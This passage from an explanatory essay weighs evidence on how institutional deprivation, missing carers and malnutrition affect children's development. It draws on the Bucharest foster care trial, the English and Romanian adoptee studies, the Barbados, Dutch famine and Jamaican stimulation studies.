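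Other results fit the model less well. The 2021 meta-analysis found no difference between the two kinds of adversity in cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks. *The Impact of Adverse Childhood Experiences on Cognitive Control Across the Lifespan*, a later meta-analysis limited to studies that followed people over time, found that deprivation did more harm to it. The model's predictions should hold best for language, yet Wade and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which threat and deprivation had similarly strong associations with poor language. They also conclude that both raise the risk of most mental health problems by similar amounts.

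Researchers have also tested whether adversities separate into threat and deprivation when nobody sorts them in advance. In *Testing Deprivation and Threat*, a preregistered analysis of a British study that followed children from infancy, Carozza, Holmes and Astle (2022) found that the two were separate dimensions. However, early deprivation clustered with later emotional functioning as well as cognition, so its effects were less confined than the model implies. *Do meaningful dimensions of childhood adversity exist?*, another preregistered analysis, found four dimensions in a British cohort and four in an American one. Three appeared in both: threat from parents, deprivation, and victimisation by others. Poverty and an unsafe neighbourhood fell under deprivation, although an unsafe neighbourhood sounds more like a threat.

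*Dimensions of early life adversity and their associations with functional brain organisation* is more relevant to the orphanages. In that sample, deprivation split into financial difficulty and parental neglect, which were associated with some shared and some distinct brain differences. This begins to separate material from social deprivation, but growing up in a poor family in a rich country is very different from growing up in a Romanian institution.

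Wade and colleagues describe a study of ordinary families that separates talk from warmth and sensitivity. Children whose carers talked to them less at 18 months went on to have weaker language, impulse control and understanding of other minds. Mothers' warmth and sensitivity had little connection with these abilities once the researchers controlled for how much the mothers talked. This supports Rutter's view that conversation matters most for cognitive development. Warmth could still matter for guilt or concern for others, which the study did not measure.

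### The objection that the categories overlap

Seth Pollak helped start this line of research in 2000 with a study that compared physically abused children with neglected children. Twenty years later he concluded that the approach was mistaken. In *Rethinking Concepts and Categories for Understanding the Neurodevelopmental Effects of Childhood Adversity*, Smith and Pollak (2020) write that it is "humbling to admit one was wrong" and raise several objections to separating threat from deprivation.

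They first argue that deprivation is threatening. A small child without a carer has nobody to protect them from danger, and hunger may feel like a threat to survival. Conversely, violent parents often withhold affection or food. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave mother rats too little material to build nests. The mothers nursed their pups less, handled them roughly and stepped on them, so one shortage produced both deprivation and threat.

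Smith and Pollak also report that more than 95% of maltreated children suffer several kinds of maltreatment. If the combination has an effect of its own, it makes no sense to adjust for one kind to study another, because there is no separate effect to find. They also object on biological grounds. Researchers have found changes in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, which help to process and regulate emotion, after both physical abuse and institutional care. Reward circuits also respond less after either kind of adversity. Stress responses depend more on the individual than on the type of stressor. Categories such as neglect come from law and social policy, so there is little reason to expect them to match differences in how the nervous system responds.

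McLaughlin and colleagues reply that their model never put children into separate categories. A child can be high on both dimensions, so researchers must measure both. They predicted shared effects on the stress response, so they don't regard those effects as a problem. They think Smith and Pollak overlook how particular experiences shape particular brain circuits through learning. For example, the amount of conversation children hear is related to activity in the brain's language areas.

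On overlap, they point out that correlations between adversities are small to moderate in the general population, well below the 0.80 at which statisticians usually start to worry. The arithmetic supports them. If two causes have a correlation of *r*, the uncertainty about the effect of each grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − *r*²)

One of the studies that Smith and Pollak list as an example of overlap found a correlation of only 0.10 between threat and deprivation, which increases the uncertainty in estimates of their separate effects by about half a percent. Even a correlation of 0.80 increases it by only two-thirds, which a larger sample can overcome. The 95% figure is consistent with this, because nearly all maltreated children may suffer several kinds of maltreatment and still differ widely in how much of each they suffer.

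This defence works for family adversity in large surveys, but it helps little with the Romanian institutions, where every deprivation increased with length of stay. At a correlation of 0.98 the uncertainty is five times as large, and at 1 the formula is undefined.

Smith and Pollak's claim that deprivation is also threatening is harder to answer with statistics. If being left alone frightens an infant, a researcher who measures threat by counting acts of violence will miss that fear and attribute its effect to deprivation. To rule this out, studies would need to measure how children experienced their circumstances. McLaughlin and colleagues agree that this deserves research but doubt that it would matter for something like language, which a child can fail to learn without being afraid.

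### A well-fed, safe child without a consistent carer

These views differ most over a child who has enough food and is safe, but whose carers work in shifts. On the cumulative-risk view, the child has one adversity and should suffer little. Any harm should be spread across many kinds of problem and look much like the harm from any other single adversity.

Smith and Pollak would question whether such a child is free of threat, since no particular person is there to protect the child. They would expect effects similar to those of other stressful childhoods, and they would expect these to vary widely depending on how each child experienced the changes of carer.

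Casler would expect the outcome to depend on what the staff did during their shifts. If they held the baby, talked to it and played with it, it should develop normally, even if it never saw the same person two days in a row.

McLaughlin and Sheridan include "consistent interactions with adults" among the inputs a child expects, so they would regard this child as partly deprived. They would predict weak language and executive functions and unusual responses to reward, but normal fear learning. If the staff talked and played enough to protect language, the remaining deprivation would be mainly emotional. The model's predictions for that case are much less definite, and none specifically concerns guilt or concern for other people.

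Under Rutter's 1972 scheme, a child with enough food and conversation should grow normally and do well on intelligence tests, and without conflict at home there would be no particular reason to expect delinquency. But if being raised by caregivers working in shifts kept the child from forming a bond with anyone in the first few years, Rutter thought, as Bowlby had, that a lasting lack of affection and guilt might follow.

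## Whether the children were already impaired

Bowlby, Casler and Rutter disagreed about which part of deprivation harms children, but all three looked for the cause in the children's surroundings. However, some of the children may have had a disability from birth, which could make them more likely to enter an institution and less likely to be adopted. A researcher who studies such a child years later may mistake the disability for an effect of the institution.

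Suppose that an institution does no harm. Of its 100 children, 20 were born with a disability that lowers their score on a test from 100 to 70, so the average is 94. Forty families each choose to adopt a child without a disability. The adopted children average 100, and the 60 who stay behind average 90. A researcher who didn't know about the disabilities might conclude that the institution had harmed the children, and that staying longer had made the harm worse.

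Whether a child was already impaired is hardest to establish in a single case. In 1970 the authorities in California found Genie, a 13-year-old girl whose father believed she was severely disabled and had kept her shut in a room for most of her life. She was badly malnourished and hardly spoke. Jay Shurley, a psychiatrist who specialised in isolation, recorded her sleep and found an unusually large number of sleep spindles (short bursts of rhythmic brain activity). These are typical of people born with a severe intellectual disability, so he concluded that Genie had been born with one. The linguist Susan Curtiss disagreed, because Genie's development advanced by about a year for every year after her rescue, which would be surprising in a child with such a disability, and because her language had features rarely found in people who have one. Genie's medical records showed no clear sign of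 disability, but the dispute remains open because nobody had tested her abilities before the isolation began.

### Risks before and after birth

Drinking during pregnancy can harm a child's attention, learning and social judgement. Mothers who drink heavily may also be more likely to give up a child or lose custody. Doctors recognise fetal alcohol syndrome partly by facial features that many children harmed by alcohol don't have, so a medical examination will miss some of the harm.

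Low birth weight is easier to document, and an institution cannot have caused it. *Designing research to study the effects of institutionalization* (Zeanah, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) reports an average birth weight of 2,767 grams for children in Bucharest's institutions and 3,338 grams for a comparison group from ordinary families in the city. If the weights in both groups followed a normal curve, about a third of the institutional children and about 4% of the others weighed less than 2,500 grams, the usual limit for low birth weight. Babies this small are more likely to have attention problems and a low IQ, wherever they grow up.

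Deaths probably had the opposite effect. Where many babies died, the frailest would have died most often, leaving fewer children with disabilities among the survivors. But an infection that kills some babies can leave others with brain damage, so the survivors were not necessarily healthy.

Adopters' choices matter most when researchers compare children who all began life in institutions. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the psychologist Barbara Tizard studied children who had spent their first two to four years in residential nurseries in London. On almost every measure, the adopted children did best and those who stayed did worst. As Zeanah and colleagues point out, the children were not randomly assigned, so the adopted children may have been different from the start. Humphreys, Miron and colleagues (2018), in *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence*, raise the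 same doubt about later adoption studies, because adoptive parents or institution staff may have picked children who were already functioning well.

### What early admission and recovery can rule out

Many Romanian parents abandoned children for reasons unrelated to the children themselves. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled the country from 1965 to 1989, banned abortion and contraception and penalised women with fewer than four or five children. Many families could not afford the children they had. By the time he fell, more than 170,000 children were living in state institutions.

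Most of the children in ERA entered institutions within weeks of birth, and those in BEIP were abandoned at birth or soon after. Their parents are therefore unlikely to have chosen institutions because of the slow speech or odd social behaviour that researchers later measured, since newborns show neither. They could, however, have been reacting to a visible condition such as Down syndrome. Early admission also does not rule out harm before birth, because an unwanted pregnancy may involve more drinking, worse nutrition or an attempted abortion.

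Children who left Romania before six months of age are better evidence against prenatal harm as the main cause, because they had been exposed to much the same risks before birth as those who left later. If these risks explained the later problems, both groups should have had those problems. But Humphreys and colleagues cite an ERA analysis in which 92% of the early group were doing well in at least six of seven areas of life at age 11, compared with 50% of the children who left later.

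The prior-disability explanation requires that the children who left late were more impaired from birth, which seems unlikely. Almost no children left before the regime fell, so a child's age on leaving depended largely on when he or she was born. Adopters could also spot a disability more easily in a three-year-old than in a three-month-old, which should have made the older adoptees healthier than average. The older adoptees could have been less healthy only if the families who accepted older children were also much more willing to accept disabled ones.

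Another approach is to measure the same child before and after a move. Let *a* stand for the effect of everything the child was born with, and *s* for the effect of the child's surroundings:

score before the move = *a* + *s*<sub>1</sub>

score after the move = *a* + *s*<sub>2</sub>

change = *s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>

Subtracting a child's earlier measurement from a later one removes any constant effect of a disability, so that effect cannot explain the change. This makes the Romanian adoptees' rapid gains in growth and IQ hard to attribute to anything they were born with. However, the subtraction does not remove effects that change with age. A child mildly harmed by alcohol before birth may fall further behind as schoolwork gets harder, and a premature baby may catch up in any environment.

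Recovery is also evidence only about the problems that went away. In 2003, Zeanah and colleagues cited the dramatic improvement of quasi-autism after adoption as a sign that institutional life had caused it. ERA's later finding that quasi-autism largely persisted into adulthood weakens that argument. The better evidence that institutional life caused quasi-autism and disinhibited behaviour is that both were rare among children who left early.

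### The Bucharest trial

Random assignment is a more reliable way to deal with prior disability, because it works even for disabilities that nobody has detected. King, Guyon-Harris and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* that the BEIP team screened 187 children aged six to 31 months in Bucharest's six institutions for young children. The team excluded 51 of them, more than a quarter, for medical conditions that severely compromise development, such as genetic syndromes, signs of fetal alcohol syndrome or a very small head. Concern about prior disability in these institutions is therefore well founded, although deprivation itself can also slow head growth.

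The screening could not detect every impairment. Only 90 of the 187 children passed a hearing test in both ears, probably because middle-ear disease was so common. Poor hearing could delay a child's speech even if carers talked to the child all day.

The researchers then wrote identifiers for the remaining 136 children on slips of paper and drew them from a hat, keeping siblings together. They assigned 68 children to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Foster care barely existed in Bucharest in 2001, so the team recruited and trained its own foster parents. The 56 foster families took in children who were about 22 months old on average, ranging from under seven months to 33 months.

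The team thought it acceptable to leave half the children in institutions because all of them would have stayed there without the study. They also promised not to interfere if the authorities found a family for a child in either group.

Random assignment spreads hidden disabilities fairly evenly between the groups, though it does not remove them. Suppose 30 of the 136 children had undiagnosed harm from alcohol. On average, 15 of them would go to foster care, and in about 19 out of 20 random assignments the number would be between 10 and 20. The confidence intervals around the results already allow for this chance imbalance. The researchers also compared the groups before any children moved and found no significant differences in age, sex, ethnicity, birth weight, development or growth.

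### Intention-to-treat analysis

Many children soon left the setting the researchers had assigned them to. By the time of the 2003 paper, 26 children in the care-as-usual group had returned to their biological families, been adopted or entered government foster homes. By age 18, all but 13 had moved into family care. In the foster care group, 37 of the 65 children followed up had left their original foster family by the last assessment at 16 to 18.

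In an *intention-to-treat* analysis, researchers compare children according to the group they were randomly assigned to, wherever they later lived. A child assigned to care as usual stays in that group for the analysis even if a family adopts the child a month later. Comparing children who were living in families with those who were not would bring back the selection problem, because a difficult child is harder to place and more likely to be sent away.

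Niu, Buzzell and colleagues (2024), in *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, compared irritability at age 16 in two ways. Teenagers living in families were 0.61 standard deviations less irritable than those who were not. The difference between the randomly assigned groups was smaller, at 0.40. The gap between these figures may arise partly because irritable teenagers were less likely to find or keep a family, and partly because so many children in the care-as-usual group had also received family care.

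When children in the comparison group receive the treatment too, the two groups become more alike. Suppose living in a family adds 10 points to a child's score, no matter what age the child moves in. If every foster care child has a family and no care-as-usual child does, the groups differ by 10 points. If four-fifths of the care-as-usual children have since found families, as roughly that share had in Bucharest by age 18, the difference falls to 2 points.

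The trial therefore gives a fair estimate of the effect of offering BEIP foster care at about 22 months instead of care as usual. It probably underestimates the effect of growing up in a family rather than an institution, because children in the usual-care group also joined families later. Still, King and colleagues found no clear sign that the overall benefits shrank as the children grew up. Either a family helped most when it came early, or the BEIP foster families gave better care than the families the other children joined.

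### The results

King and colleagues combined 7,088 observations from 130 of the children, covering ages 30 months to 18 years. In the table, a positive number means the foster care group did better. Effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the children's scores varied. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Benefit of foster care | 95% confidence interval |
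|---|---|---|
| **IQ, growth and brain activity combined** | **0.26** | **0.07 to 0.46** |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| EEG alpha power | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| **All psychiatric symptoms combined** | **0.25** | **0.08 to 0.42** |
| Reactive attachment disorder | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| Disinhibited social engagement disorder | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Emotional problems | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
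| Conduct problems | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| ADHD symptoms | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |

EEG alpha power is the share of the brain's electrical activity in the alpha rhythm, which usually strengthens as children mature. Children with reactive attachment disorder are withdrawn and rarely seek comfort from a carer. Disinhibited social engagement disorder is the diagnostic name for disinhibited social behaviour.

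Since the groups differed only by chance at the start, prior disability is very unlikely to explain these benefits. Foster care reduced disinhibited behaviour, so at least some of that behaviour must have depended on the children's surroundings after about age two. The behaviour was not completely fixed by then, although in ERA it persisted through two decades of family life.

The benefits could also make a practical difference. Humphreys and colleagues counted 12-year-olds as functioning well if they met the standard in at least six of seven areas, including school, health, friendships and family life. In the foster care group, 56% were functioning well, compared with 23% of the care-as-usual group.

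The figures for attachment disorders are less secure than those for IQ and growth. The attachment scores came from carers' reports, and carers necessarily knew which children were in foster care. King and colleagues acknowledge that foster parents may describe their children more favourably than institutional staff do. The scores are also hard to interpret. A child whose carers change with every shift may have nobody in particular to go to for comfort, so a high score for reactive attachment disorder may partly reflect the child's present situation. That would fit the finding that the benefit was larger at younger ages, when more of the care-as-usual children were still in institutions.

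ERA found more inattention and overactivity after long deprivation, but the trial showed no clear effect of foster care on ADHD symptoms. Low birth weight or alcohol before birth could have caused these symptoms in both groups. The harm could also have occurred in the institution before the children moved, so that foster care came too late to prevent it. ERA's early leavers faced similar risks before birth but had few lasting problems, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

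Random assignment does not show why the foster care group still did worse than children who had never lived in an institution. At age 12, the average IQ was 70 in the care-as-usual group, 79 in the foster care group and 98 in the comparison group from ordinary families. Foster care had closed about a third of the gap. Early institutional life, later changes of family or problems from before birth could account for the rest. Children were not randomly assigned to grow up in ordinary families, so this comparison may be affected by the selection bias that the trial was meant to avoid.

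Humphreys and colleagues found that 79% of children placed in foster care before 20 months of age were functioning well at age 12, compared with 46% of those placed later. Earlier placement may well have helped, but the older toddlers still in institutions in 2001 had remained there while other children went home or were adopted, and they may have been harder to place. King and colleagues also found that earlier placement was associated with higher IQ, but its overall advantage across IQ, growth and brain activity had largely faded by age 16.

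### What the trial could not separate

The trial provides strong evidence that moving to a foster family helped, but the move changed many things at once. In the largest of the Bucharest institutions, a standard unit housed 36 children. Staff worked eight-hour shifts, and a child might meet 17 of them in a week. At meals, a carer fed several children in turn, a bite at a time, and rarely spoke. The children slept, washed and played on the unit's timetable.

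In a foster home, the child had the same carers every day, different food and a different place to sleep. BEIP paid the foster parents a salary and met the children's material needs. Social workers visited every ten days at first and gave advice on behaviour. The project also ran groups that taught foster parents how to encourage language through play. A child who moved was therefore likely to get more conversation and individual attention, and perhaps better food and less stress.

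The researchers chose at random which children moved, but these changes came together for the children who did, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed to the benefit. Niu and colleagues also note that every child lived either in a family or in an institution, so the researchers could not separate the benefit of gaining a family from the benefit of leaving the institution.

Niu and colleagues think better interactions with carers were probably the main cause of the improvement, and they cite an earlier BEIP analysis in support. Observers had rated the quality of care, so researchers could test whether children who received better care also did better. This is useful evidence, but researchers did not randomly assign the quality of care within the foster homes. The most responsive foster parents may also have cooked better meals and talked more, and an easier child may have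 brought out more responsive care.

The pattern of benefits is also inconclusive. The largest effect was on reactive attachment disorder, as one would expect if a consistent carer mattered most. But IQ improved by about as much as disinhibited behaviour, even though BEIP designed its foster care mainly to improve relationships. A good relationship may help a child to think and learn, or the additional conversation may have raised IQ by itself.

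To separate the effects of food, conversation and a consistent carer, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, for example by giving some institutions better food and others fixed carers. Food could well have mattered in Bucharest, because the foster children also grew bigger. The extra growth may have had causes other than better food, but it shows that the move affected their bodies as well as their social lives.

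## Whether malnutrition explains the social effects

If malnutrition alone caused the unusual social behaviour of children from the Romanian institutions, that behaviour would not be evidence that children need a carer, let alone that values depend on having one.

### Dividing the Romanian adoptees by weight

Some of the children in ERA arrived in the UK at a normal weight despite a long stay in an institution, and the researchers used this variation to separate the effects of poor nutrition from those of poor care. They counted children as subnourished if they weighed at least 1.5 standard deviations less than the UK norm on arrival. Only about 7% of British children are that light. They used length of stay as a proxy for psychosocial deprivation, the lack of personal care and stimulation. Together, the two measures roughly divided the children into four groups by nutrition and deprivation,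 which a comparison of orphanage children with family children can't do.

The researchers could then ask whether underweight children did worse than heavier children who had stayed equally long, and whether long stays harmed even children of normal weight. Up to age 11, subnutrition had a substantial effect only on IQ. Length of stay affected every outcome, including quasi-autism and disinhibited behaviour.

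Weight on arrival predicted IQ, so it was a usable measure of hunger, even though a single weighing at the end of a child's stay is crude. An equally large effect on social behaviour should therefore have shown up too. A smaller one could have been missed, because an IQ test is more reliable than a parent's account of how a child treats strangers.

Long-stay children had small heads even at a normal weight, so a shortage of calories cannot be the only cause of their reduced brain growth. In the later study of the adoptees' adult brains, smaller brains were associated with lower IQ and more symptoms of ADHD. Deprivation may therefore lead to those two problems by reducing brain growth. But a lack of conversation or a lack of iron could each reduce brain growth, so brain size does not show which was responsible.

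Rutter and colleagues acknowledged that a normal weight does not rule out a lack of specific nutrients. A child can fill up on starchy food and still get too little iron, iodine or protein. These shortages would probably have grown worse the longer a child stayed. If so, the effects linked to length of stay could come from poor diet as well as poor care.

Weight on arrival could also miss hunger that a child had already recovered from. Suppose hunger does all the harm and lowers a child's score on a test by 10 points. Of 50 children with long stays, 40 have gone hungry at some time, and of 50 with short stays, 10 have. Half of the hungry children in each group regain a normal weight before they are adopted. That leaves 30 long-stay children of normal weight, 20 of whom have gone hungry, and 45 short-stay children of normal weight, 5 of whom have. Hunger lowers the average score of these long-stay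 children by 6.7 points and that of the short-stay children by 1.1. A longer stay would seem to harm children of normal weight even though hunger caused the whole difference.

If malnutrition explained the social effects, long-stay children who were still underweight on arrival would have lost the full 10 points and done worse than long-stay children of normal weight. The English and Romanian Adoptees (ERA) study found such a difference in IQ but no substantial difference in social behaviour.

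### How a lack of care can stunt growth

Another reason body weight is an imperfect measure of diet is that poor care can itself stop a child growing. Doctors call this *psychosocial short stature*. They confirm the diagnosis when a child who has grown poorly in a harsh or neglectful home begins to grow normally after leaving it, without medical treatment.

*Emotional Deprivation in Children* divides the condition by age. In infants under two, the main problem is usually too little food. In one study, 16 such infants gained weight in hospital with either minimal or intensive mothering, as long as they got enough calories. They kept gaining at home while a researcher was there to make sure they ate, and some mothers admitted they had been withholding food.

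Many children over two or three with psychosocial short stature, however, have a normal weight for their height, and some eat and drink enormous amounts, hoard food or take it from dustbins. Starvation raises the level of growth hormone but makes the body resist its effects, so the child burns fat for energy and grows less. Many of these older children instead have too little growth hormone. They begin to recover soon after they leave home, which is too quickly for extra food alone to explain, according to the review.

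The same review describes an accidental experiment in two German orphanages after the Second World War. The British nutritionist Elsie Widdowson planned to test the effect of extra food. Both orphanages served the same meagre rations for six months, and then one added bread, jam and orange juice. At the same time, a harsh housemother moved there from the other orphanage. She often humiliated children in front of the others at mealtimes, but spared eight favourites she had brought with her.

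| Orphanage | Average gain, first six months | Average gain, second six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra food and the harsh housemother in the second period | 1.4 kg | 0.8 kg |
| No extra food; the harsh housemother left after the first period | 0.4 kg | 2.0 kg |

The children gained less weight with the extra food than they had without it, while the favourites did well. There were only two orphanages, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result. The children may also have eaten less because they were afraid at meals, in which case fear affected their weight partly through their diet.

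A Romanian adoptee's low weight could likewise have resulted from poor care, either through hormones or because a hurried carer fed the child too little. Weight would then be partly a mediator, and adjusting for it would make the harm from poor care look smaller than it was. An undetected lack of nutrients would make that harm look larger. ERA's data do not show which error was larger.

Psychosocial short stature also makes one of ERA's results harder to explain. If the lightest children were either the hungriest or the most neglected, they should have had more social problems under either explanation, but they did not. Defenders of the social explanation can reply that no child in these institutions had a regular carer, so light and heavy children lacked that input equally. Defenders of the hunger explanation could similarly suggest that all the children lacked some nutrient, whatever their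 weight. That is possible, but nobody has identified a nutrient deficiency that produces disinhibited behaviour.

### Malnourished children in Barbados

ERA's results suggest that malnutrition was not the main cause of the adoptees' social problems, but it may still affect social behaviour. To study that, researchers have followed malnourished children who lived with their families. This rules out the effects of institutional care, but not those of poverty. *Some aspects of the longterm effects of malnutrition*, an early review, describes a "poverty syndrome" in which a lack of food comes with a lack of stimulation, education and resources.

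The longest-running example is the Barbados Nutrition Study. According to *Spectral quantitative and semi-quantitative EEG provide complementary information*, a later study of the participants' brain activity, the Barbados study began with 129 children born between 1967 and 1972 who had suffered moderate to severe malnutrition in their first year, weighing less than 75% of the expected weight for their age. The researchers matched them with 129 healthy classmates of the same age and sex.

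Two features make the study more informative than most. First, the researchers accepted only children with a normal birth weight, a good medical score at birth and no sign of early brain illness. This matters because, as Kirolos, Goyheneix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neurodevelopmental, cognitive, behavioural and mental health impairments following childhood malnutrition*, disabled children are more likely to become malnourished. They may be hard to feed, or their families may treat them differently when food is short. Second, the malnutrition did not return after the first year, because the government gave the families subsidised food, medical care, home visits and part-time nursery places until the children were 12. It is therefore hard to blame continuing hunger for any later difference between these children and their classmates.

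For *Infant malnutrition predicts conduct problems in adolescents* (2012), Galler, Bryce and colleagues asked 56 of the previously malnourished children and 60 classmates about their own behaviour between the ages of 11 and 17. The malnourished group reported more conduct problems. Lower IQ and poorer conditions at home accounted for part of the difference. *Early malnutrition predicts parent reports of externalizing behaviors at ages 9–17* (Galler, Bryce and colleagues, 2011) found that parents also reported more aggressive and disruptive behaviour in the malnourished group.

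Differences remained at about age 40. In *The putative role of the microbiota in the development of neuropsychiatric disorders* (2026), Jama, Khan and Collins report that the previously malnourished adults were more prone to negative emotions and less outgoing, less open to new experience and less conscientious. Low intelligence does not seem to explain this, because the differences persisted when the researchers left out people with low IQs (Science News, *Early malnutrition bodes ill for adult personality*).

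This is fairly good evidence that something about malnutrition in the first year has lasting social effects, but the cause may not have been the lack of food. The children went into hospital as babies, so most were probably separated from their mothers for a time, the kind of experience Bowlby blamed. Their families may also have differed from their classmates' families before the malnutrition began. *Impact of Early Childhood Malnutrition on Adult Brain Function*, another study of the participants, mentions signs that malnutrition in Barbados at the time was related to early weaning and the choice of weaning food. A mother might wean early because she had to go back to work, was ill or was depressed, and each of these could affect a child in other ways.

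Many of the mothers reported symptoms of depression during the support programme. Janina Galler, who led the research, suggests that early hunger may have altered the babies' brains, or made the babies more distressed and wary and so more vulnerable to poor parenting. If the second explanation is right, the harm would still depend partly on how the parents treated them.

*Nutrition, Sleep, and Exercise as Healthy Behaviors in Schizotypy*, a review, summarises a comparison of 77 previously malnourished adults with 62 others. The malnourished group had more symptoms of schizotypal personality disorder, which involves odd beliefs and discomfort in close relationships. The association was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for childhood maltreatment and standard of living. Adjusting for maltreatment removed a confounder if the maltreatment did not result from the child's hunger,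 but it removed part of hunger's own effect if hungry, irritable babies provoke harsher treatment.

Researchers in Mauritius examined three-year-olds for physical signs of malnutrition, such as cracks at the corners of the mouth, thin hair and severe anaemia. Some of these signs can appear in children who are not underweight, so the study partly covers the shortages that ERA's measure would have missed. The 353 children with such signs were more aggressive or hyperactive at eight than 1,206 others, and had more conduct disorder at 17. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for psychosocial adversity in the family, although no such measure captures every difference between families.

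Kirolos and colleagues searched for studies of this kind in poorer countries. Five of the seven that used behavioural questionnaires found differences between malnourished and other children. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate because many studies had not measured important confounders, but they rated the evidence for slower early development and poorer school achievement as strong.

Malnutrition probably can alter social behaviour, but the studies of malnourished children in Barbados and Mauritius mostly found aggression, poor conduct and anxious or withdrawn personalities. The Romanian adoptees did not show this pattern at six. If malnutrition had caused their social behaviour, we would expect it to look more like that of the children in those studies.

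### The Dutch famine

A famine is a better natural experiment than ordinary malnutrition because it affects families regardless of how well they look after their children. Between October 1944 and May 1945, the German army severely restricted food supplies to the western Netherlands, and official rations in the cities fell below 1,000 calories a day. Supplies recovered soon after liberation, so researchers know fairly precisely when each pregnancy overlapped with the famine.

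Dutch men had a psychiatric examination at 18, when the army called them up, as Relias Media's *The Effects of Famine on Prenatal Development* explains. Neugebauer (1999), in *Prenatal exposure to wartime famine and development of antisocial personality disorder*, used records of these examinations to compare men whose mothers had starved during pregnancy with men born in the same years whose mothers had not. Men exposed to severe famine in the first six months of pregnancy had about two and a half times the odds of being diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, in which people persistently disregard the rights of others and may deceive or hurt them without remorse. Exposure only in the last three months made no clear difference.

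Of the findings on hunger, this one comes closest to the affectionless character that Bowlby described, yet these boys had not been taken from their mothers. If hunger before birth can make a lack of remorse more likely, then a lack of remorse in a deprived child does not by itself show that a missing relationship caused it.

However, the famine does not isolate the effect of hunger, because the same mothers also went through a freezing winter, military occupation and the fear of losing their families, and some ate tulip bulbs and other things not normally eaten. Fewer women conceived during the famine, and those who did may have been healthier or better at finding food than the rest. The army's doctors examined only men, and diagnosed them after a short examination. The effect also extended beyond antisocial behaviour. Hoek, Susser and colleagues, in *Schizoid personality disorder after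 prenatal exposure to famine*, found that men conceived at the height of the famine were more likely to be diagnosed with schizoid personality disorder, which involves emotional coldness and little interest in other people. Jama and colleagues add schizophrenia and serious mood disorders. This range of problems looks more like general damage to the developing brain than the loss of any one ability.

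The famine findings also have limited relevance to orphanages because these men were hungry before birth, whereas the Romanian children were hungry mainly afterwards. Hunger before birth also would not explain why children who left the orphanages late did so much worse than those who left early.

### What happens when researchers provide food

Researchers can control diet in animal experiments. *Early Postnatal Protein-Calorie Malnutrition and Cognition* (Laus, Vales and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which some rats received a diet with 6% protein in infancy and others a diet with 16%. The malnourished rats began to play with other rats later than usual and were still playing at an age when rats have normally stopped, so malnutrition changed their social development. But other experiments in the same review found that malnourished mother rats also behave differently, for example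 by taking longer to gather their pups. It is therefore hard, even in a laboratory, to underfeed a suckling animal without changing the care it receives.

Something similar can happen in people. In a poor Mexican village, researchers gave 17 mothers extra food during pregnancy and breastfeeding, and later gave their babies as much milk and baby food as they needed to grow well. Another 17 pairs of mothers and babies ate as usual. The better-fed babies slept less, played more and refused to be carried wrapped up. By nine months, both parents were giving them more stimulation and rewards. By 18 months, they were more demanding and disobedient, and their mothers interacted with them in more complex ways.

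Hunger may do harm partly by reducing the social input a child receives. A weak, quiet baby gets little attention because it demands little. Hunger and missing social input would then each explain part of the harm to the same child. In an understaffed institution, though, a well-fed baby who demanded more attention might not have received it.

Trials of extra food have mostly measured cognitive ability. In Guatemala, children who received a protein supplement did better in reading, vocabulary and arithmetic than children who received only extra energy, and the girls had more education some 20 years later. In a Colombian trial, some families received food, some lessons for the mother on child development, and some both. The food mainly improved the children's movement skills, while the lessons mainly improved their language. Laus and colleagues report that the two effects appeared to be independent.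 Neither trial shows whether food changes how children treat other people.

### The Jamaican trial

A trial in Kingston, Jamaica, came closer to answering that question, because researchers followed the children into adulthood and examined violence as well as IQ. It began in 1987 with 129 toddlers from poor neighbourhoods, aged between nine and 24 months (Walker, Chang and colleagues, 2021, *Cognitive, psychosocial, and behaviour gains at age 31 years*). All were *stunted*, meaning more than two standard deviations shorter than the norm for their age. The researchers randomly assigned them to two years of food supplements, stimulation, both or neither. The review *Diet and Mental Health Relationships in Caribbean Populations* gives the number in each group who took part again at 22.

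| Group | Food supplement | Stimulation | Completed the trial | Followed up at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 33 | 26 |
| Food only | Yes | No | 32 | 26 |
| Stimulation only | No | Yes | 30 | 24 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 32 | 29 |

The supplement was a kilogram of milk-based formula each week. For stimulation, a community health worker came to the home for about an hour a week and played with the mother and child. She encouraged the mother to talk and respond to the child, praise success and make such play part of the daily routine. She left homemade toys and simple picture books, and exchanged them at the next visit. The sessions taught ideas such as colour, shape and number, and included many small problems to solve. All four groups received weekly visits from a health worker and free health care, so a visitor's company alone cannot explain the results.

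| Age | Effect of the food supplement | Effect of stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | Better development | Better development, by 0.69 standard deviations |
| 17 | No significant effect | Higher IQ, better vocabulary and reading, less depression |
| 22 | No lasting benefit | Higher IQ, more education, higher income, less violence |
| 31 | Not reported separately | Higher IQ, more conscientiousness, less depression; no clear difference in violence |

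Stimulation and the supplement both helped at first, and the children who received the two together caught up with children who were not stunted. The effect of stimulation on IQ was no longer detectable at seven but returned at 11 and lasted. At 31, the average IQ was 78 in the two groups that received stimulation and 72 in the two that did not. Jama and colleagues conclude that the supplement alone had no lasting cognitive or psychiatric benefit.

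The results for violence are less consistent. At 22, people who had received stimulation reported less violent behaviour than the others. At 31, they reported slightly fewer fights and less use of weapons, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They did slightly worse on a second scale, which covered guns and gangs, though this could easily be chance. Walker and colleagues suggest that violence may be more common in this population at 22, which would make a difference easier to see. The result at 22 may also have been partly luck, since it came from only 105 people.

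Walker and colleagues also followed children from the same neighbourhoods who had not been stunted. At 31, these people had the highest IQs but reported more violence than either group of stunted children. They were not part of the random assignment, so something other than height may explain the difference. Still, if early malnutrition were a major cause of violence in Kingston, one would expect them to have reported less violence.

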